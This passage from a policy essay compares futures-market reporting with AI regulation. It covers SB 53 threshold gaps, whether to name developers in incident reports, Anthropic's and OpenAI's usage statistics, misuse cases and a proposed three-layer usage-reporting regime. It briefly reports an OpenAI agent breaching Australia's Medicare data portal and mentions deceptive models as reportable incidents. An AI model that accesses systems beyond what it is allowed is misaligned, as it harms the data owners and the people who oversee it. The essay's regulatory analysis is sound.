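SB 53's definitions leave other gaps:

- **Borrowed models.** A company that takes a published 2 × 10²⁶ model and retrains it with 10²⁴ operations hasn't itself used enough computing to be a frontier developer, even if the retraining removes the model's safeguards.
- **Divided work.** The law counts affiliates' revenue together but doesn't clearly do the same for their computing. Read literally, two sister companies that each contribute 6 × 10²⁵ operations to one model could both escape, though a court might not accept this.
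- **Many runs.** Ten models of 9 × 10²⁵ operations each use nine times the threshold in total, but none of them is a frontier model.
- **No revenue.** A start-up with billions from investors and no sales can't be a "large" developer. If it trains a huge model and doesn't release it, it has to report incidents but doesn't have to file a framework, a model report or an internal-use summary.

The futures rules suggest remedies for some of these problems. A version of the common-control rule could add up a company's training operations over a year, across all its affiliates and models. It would also cover the start-up if the law dropped the revenue test for confidential filings. It wouldn't cover a small company that improves a borrowed model. For that case, testing the model's abilities would work better than counting operations.

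The threshold also has to be easy to change. The CFTC sets reporting levels in its own regulations, and the European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold itself. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, criticised this arrangement as too hard to update. SB 53 sensibly instructs the department to favour definitions that people outside the company can verify. A count of operations is fairly easy to verify, more so than a judgment about a model's abilities.

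### Names and secrets

The best argument for naming companies is that anonymity protects them poorly when there are only five or ten. Readers will guess, sometimes wrongly, and an innocent company can't easily clear itself. Names also make rules about companies' statements enforceable. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and employees or auditors can check a statement only if they know which company made it. Customers also need names to choose between models.

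There is a strong case for keeping training plans secret. A rival that knows when a run will end can hurry its own release, perhaps by cutting its testing. Foreign governments and criminals would like to know where the weights are and how the company guards them. A description of a model's training could also help others copy the model, which is the company's most valuable property.

Publishing the name of the company involved in an incident is often safer than publishing the method. A summary that removes the names but keeps the descriptions therefore protects companies' reputations more than it protects the public. California could instead publish each incident's date, type and developer, and whether the developer has fixed the cause, while keeping the method confidential.

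Publishing names would make some developers slower to report. Whether a deceptive model has "materially increased" catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment, and a company that expects bad publicity has a reason to decide that it hasn't. AI incidents could have two reporting thresholds, as short positions do in Europe. Near misses would go only to the regulator, and serious cases would be published with the developer's name. Developers would probably try to classify incidents just below the public threshold, much as short sellers in Germany kept their positions just below theirs. An auditor would have to read the near-miss reports to see how many should have been published.

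## Reporting model usage

Totals for model usage can cover millions of people, so they reveal much less about any one participant than totals for training runs, which describe five or ten companies. In this respect, usage data resembles corn futures data more than compute or training data does. The largest AI companies already publish usage totals, but each chooses its own categories and keeps the underlying records.

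### How Anthropic counts conversations

Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the tool behind it, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. It processes a sample of conversations in five steps:

1. A model answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
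2. Software groups similar answers.
3. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
5. A final check removes summaries that still contain private information.

A tenant's request for a letter to a named landlord might become "write a letter disputing a rent increase" in the first step and end up in a group about housing disputes. Analysts see the group and its size but not the letter.

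In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Anthropic's usage-analysis tool, Clio, identified the right categories with 94 percent accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so expense doesn't explain why companies publish so little. Tamkin and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, offered a better explanation, that competitors could learn about a company's customers from usage data.

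Anthropic's first study covered a million conversations on the Free and Pro plans and left out business customers. In the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) counted use of its chat app, its office agent Cowork, its coding agent Claude Code, and its API, which lets other companies' software use Claude. The API figures include only direct traffic to Anthropic, not use through cloud companies. In chat and Cowork, the most common outputs were explanations (17 percent of conversations), documents and reports (15 percent), and guidance (11 percent).

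For the previous edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a single week in February. It now samples continuously, which matters because usage varies with the calendar. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. As of mid-November, Anthropic had last updated its public dashboard on 26 June.

Anthropic studies other kinds of use separately. *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews that Anthropic's economists conducted at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Readers can't add interviews, agent hours and conversations together, and none of these publications breaks down usage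 or revenue by client.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's equivalent is Signals, which it updated on 26 October 2026. It covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 data files. They classify a million messages a month from adults over 27 months. A language model gives each message one of 23 labels, which OpenAI groups into seven topics. These are some of the results:

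| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

OpenAI's figures exclude business accounts, people who don't let it train on their data, and its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI warns that they probably understate business and technical use. The fall in technical help may therefore reflect programmers moving to Codex as much as losing interest. If people sent about 10 Codex requests, all technical, for every 100 ChatGPT messages, counting those requests would bring the technical share back to 13.5 percent.

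OpenAI's earlier method note, *Download data and methodology*, also excluded messages from banned accounts. That makes sense for a study of ordinary use, but it leaves out the users an investigator would most want to know about.

The figures become less reliable as they get more detailed, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *Data Dictionary* for an earlier version of the data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduced data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. About 32 percent of a million monthly messages are work-related, so an even spread would leave only about 20 for each activity in each country.

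### Moving tutoring out of practical guidance

Practical guidance has been OpenAI's largest topic every month since March 2025. It includes how-to advice, ideas, health and fitness questions, and tutoring. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper that OpenAI wrote with economists from Harvard and Duke, put tutoring and teaching at about 10 percent of messages. If that share has held, giving tutoring its own line would change the ranking:

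| Topic, September 2026 | OpenAI's grouping | Tutoring counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.1% | About 18% |
| Writing | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Tutoring | Part of practical guidance | About 10% |

Classifying messages differently would put writing back near the top, roughly level with requests for information, even if nobody used ChatGPT differently. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts information requests at about one message in five. The CFTC's reclassification of one oil trader in 2008 had a similar effect on speculators' published share.

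Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides an independent comparison with OpenAI's usage figures. Over a year, 73,852 Americans shared their ChatGPT conversations with the university, which sorted 3.4 million conversations into 28 subjects. Health was the most common, at one conversation in ten. OpenAI's figures don't show this separately because its seven topics put health questions under practical guidance. The Rutgers volunteers may also differ from other users, so the two sets of figures might not match exactly even with the same categories.

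A company's sampling method can also change the usage shares it reports. For its 2025 paper, OpenAI picked conversations at random and then one message from each, whereas for Signals it picks messages at random. If one conversation has 18 messages about a computer program and another has two about a train timetable, the first method gives each topic half of the total, while the second gives programming 90 percent. OpenAI says the switch altered some of its published shares.

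### A company's table and a regulator's

| | Commitments of Traders | OpenAI's Signals | Anthropic's Economic Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the categories | CFTC | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who holds the records | CFTC, with copies at the brokers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Coverage | All large traders, usually 70 to 90 percent of open interest | A sample from individual plans | A sample from several products |
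| Timing | A fixed weekly schedule, due to become twice weekly | When OpenAI releases a new version | When Anthropic releases a new edition |

Exchange figures help CFTC staff spot errors in a broker's report, and staff can make the broker correct them. No outsider can check either company's usage data this way or require corrections. If one company dropped an embarrassing category, readers might notice the gap but couldn't recover the figures.

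The companies are more open than the CFTC in one respect. OpenAI publishes the exact instructions its classifier follows, so researchers can test them on public conversations. The CFTC keeps its decisions about individual traders confidential.

### Who knew about an account, and who was told

Anthropic promises on its privacy page that its usage tool focuses on broad patterns and never analyses a specific person's or customer's behaviour. Companies investigate individual accounts separately, although aggregate data sometimes help them do so. Tamkin and colleagues described finding a network of automated accounts that produced spam aimed at search engines. The pattern showed up only when the tool grouped conversations together, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

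Companies publish some of these investigations as misuse reports. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Iranian operators had placed nearly 100 articles under seven fake journalists' names. Such reports warn the public about particular methods, but the company picks the cases, so readers can't tell how many campaigns it found but didn't describe.

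A company's willingness to report an account depends on whose account it is:

| Case | Who knew first | Who learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected distillation | The AI companies, from their account records | The public, from Anthropic in February 2026 and US agencies in September |
| A future attacker's banned account | OpenAI, in June 2025 | Canadian police, after the attack in February 2026 |
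| Medicare portal breach, June 2026 | OpenAI, by September at the latest | The Australian government, in September |
| The largest business customers | Each AI company, from its bills | Usually nobody, unless the company or the customer announces it |

#### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

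On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

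A broker loses fees when it reports a client, but an AI company that reports a distiller may slow down a rival, so it has a reason to report eagerly and perhaps to exaggerate. Outsiders can't check the account records, so a named company that denies the charge has no neutral body to appeal to. A regulator that held several AI companies' records could compare them before publishing any names.

#### A banned account in British Columbia

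The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police but decided the case didn't meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent threat. The user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and OpenAI then contacted the police. A ban protects the company's service but does little to protect anyone else, since the user can switch to another company's.

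#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The right remedy depends on when OpenAI found out. If its staff knew in June, Australia would have heard months earlier under a legal deadline like New York's 72 hours, provided the law required notice to the affected country. If they learned only in September, the failure was in the company's monitoring, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have helped. An auditor could determine when they knew by reading the agent's logs and the staff's messages.

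#### Large customers

The customers who bring in the most money have attracted the least public attention. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. This helps investors judge how much the company depends on one customer, but it doesn't show what the customer uses the model for, such as writing advertisements or running a power grid.

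### A design with three layers

None of the frontier AI rules described in the last section requires a regular table of usage. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report usage trends, the fields in which customers use a model, and expected future uses. Only government would receive this information.

European law has some precedents for usage reporting. The Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms publish their user numbers every six months and give approved researchers access to internal data. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can consider how many users a model has when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Neither law requires a regular table of what people do with AI.

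The futures system suggests a fuller arrangement in three layers, though this is an inference and no government has adopted it:

| Layer | Who sees it | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public totals | Everyone | Amount and type of use, in common categories | One large customer can dominate a category |
| Confidential reports | The regulator | Very large or suspicious accounts, by name | Users can split accounts or run models themselves |
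| Audited samples | Auditors, who publish their conclusions | Conversations that test the companies' figures | A sample will usually miss rare misuse |

#### Public totals

OpenAI already sorts work messages by activities from O*NET, the US government's occupational database, and Anthropic matches tasks to standard American occupations, so a regulator could build common categories from these. It would have to define them carefully, because a table of tasks doesn't reliably show who is using the model. Managers made up 23 percent of the people in Anthropic's 2026 survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of Claude sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other work.

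Each company would also state how much of its total use the figures cover, including business accounts and agents. When a category changed, the company would publish the old and new versions together for a year.

Privacy protections that work for consumers can fail for businesses. OpenAI uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures. It requires that for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one user, and any set of possible results *S*, the publishing method *M* satisfies

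Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Differential privacy adds random noise to published results so that they look almost the same whether or not the data include any one user. A smaller *ε* gives more protection. For a simple total, the typical amount of noise is Δ/*ε*, where Δ is the most that one user could change the total. With *ε* set to 1, hiding someone who sent 50 of 200,000 messages takes noise of about 50 messages, which hardly affects the total. AI companies bill by the token, a short piece of text. Hiding a business that used 340 billion of a category's 400 billion tokens would take noise of about 340 billion tokens, which would make the total useless.

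A minimum number of accounts doesn't solve this problem either. Even if sixty businesses shared that category, the second-largest, with 40 billion tokens, could estimate the largest's usage at 360 billion, only 6 percent too high. Business figures need a dominance test and broader categories than consumer figures do.

#### Confidential reports

AI companies would automatically report any customer whose use exceeded a set level, which they could check from billing records. They would also report suspicious accounts, which takes judgment. Each report would identify who pays for the account, who directs it, how much it uses and for what stated purpose, but would not include the conversations. A cloud company that resells a model would report its own large customers, as a broker with a pooled account does. The regulator could then add up one customer's use across several AI companies, which none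 of them can do alone.

Users could evade a reporting level based only on size by splitting their usage across accounts. Anthropic's figures for the suspected distillers average about 670 exchanges per account, which a heavy ordinary user could easily reach. The companies would have to link accounts by payment details, timing and similar requests, then report each group as one customer. The common-control rule in futures reporting works the same way, except that here the companies would have to find the connections themselves.

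Some users would escape reporting completely. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on private or rented computers. No model company sees that use, although a compute provider may see a large amount of chip time.

The duty to report suspicions could also produce too many reports. American banks, casinos, money-transfer companies and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. A bank risks a penalty for failing to report but rarely for reporting too much, and an AI company under a similar rule would probably also report too much.

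#### Audited samples

A pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August comes closest to this layer. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. They received only grouped results, not the conversations themselves. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved people handing Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

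Anthropic could review the researchers' findings only for privacy, accuracy, confidential business information and details that would help people break its rules. It withheld or altered less than 5 percent of the categories in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that the studies excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers.

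The method can also mislead. If a researcher asks the tool to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one each time, however trivial. Researchers tested their questions on a public set of conversations whose users were more casual than Claude's, and some questions then produced misleading categories. These errors are hard to catch without reading the original conversations.

An official audit could fix some of this. The auditor would choose the sample, include business and banned accounts, and read some original conversations on the company's servers under a duty of secrecy. A random sample of only 10,000 messages would usually be enough to check OpenAI's 4.6 percent figure for technical help to within about 0.4 percentage points.

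Sampling is much worse at finding dangerous users. If one conversation in a million involves a serious crime, a sample of 250,000 has only about a 22 percent chance of including at least one. The tool would discard a single such conversation, because one is too few to form a group.

### Privacy and state surveillance

A futures position is commercially sensitive, but a person's conversations with an AI model can reveal an illness, a divorce or a political plan. Even grouped results carry some risk. Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results, and they failed. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of the tool that its summaries could leak medical details from up to 65 percent of the artificial conversations targeted. The paper argued that the Imperial audit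 had not ruled out such leaks.

Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. It accepts that readers can sometimes recover a hidden count by elimination. For example, if 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic treats this as harmful only when it exposes something about an identifiable person or organisation.

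The larger danger is that a government could use the confidential reports to watch its critics. "Suspicious" can come to include organising a protest or asking about an illegal abortion, and the people reported would probably never know. Even if officials were honest, mistakes would be common. Suppose a platform has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and a screening system catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in 10,000. It would report 90 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people.

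Legal limits could reduce both problems. Automatic reports could cover only businesses, whose use is closer to a commercial position. Individuals' accounts would go to the authorities only when there was specific evidence of serious harm. Officials would need a court order to read conversations and could not use the reports for immigration, tax or political purposes. The Commodity Exchange Act is a weak model for these limits because it lets the CFTC pass traders' information to other federal agencies.

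Technology companies already publish how many requests for user data they receive from governments. The regulator could likewise publish how many of these reports it receives each year, how many lead to an investigation and how many it shares with other agencies. These counts would not name any users, and a sudden rise in any of them would give legislators and courts a reason to look into it.
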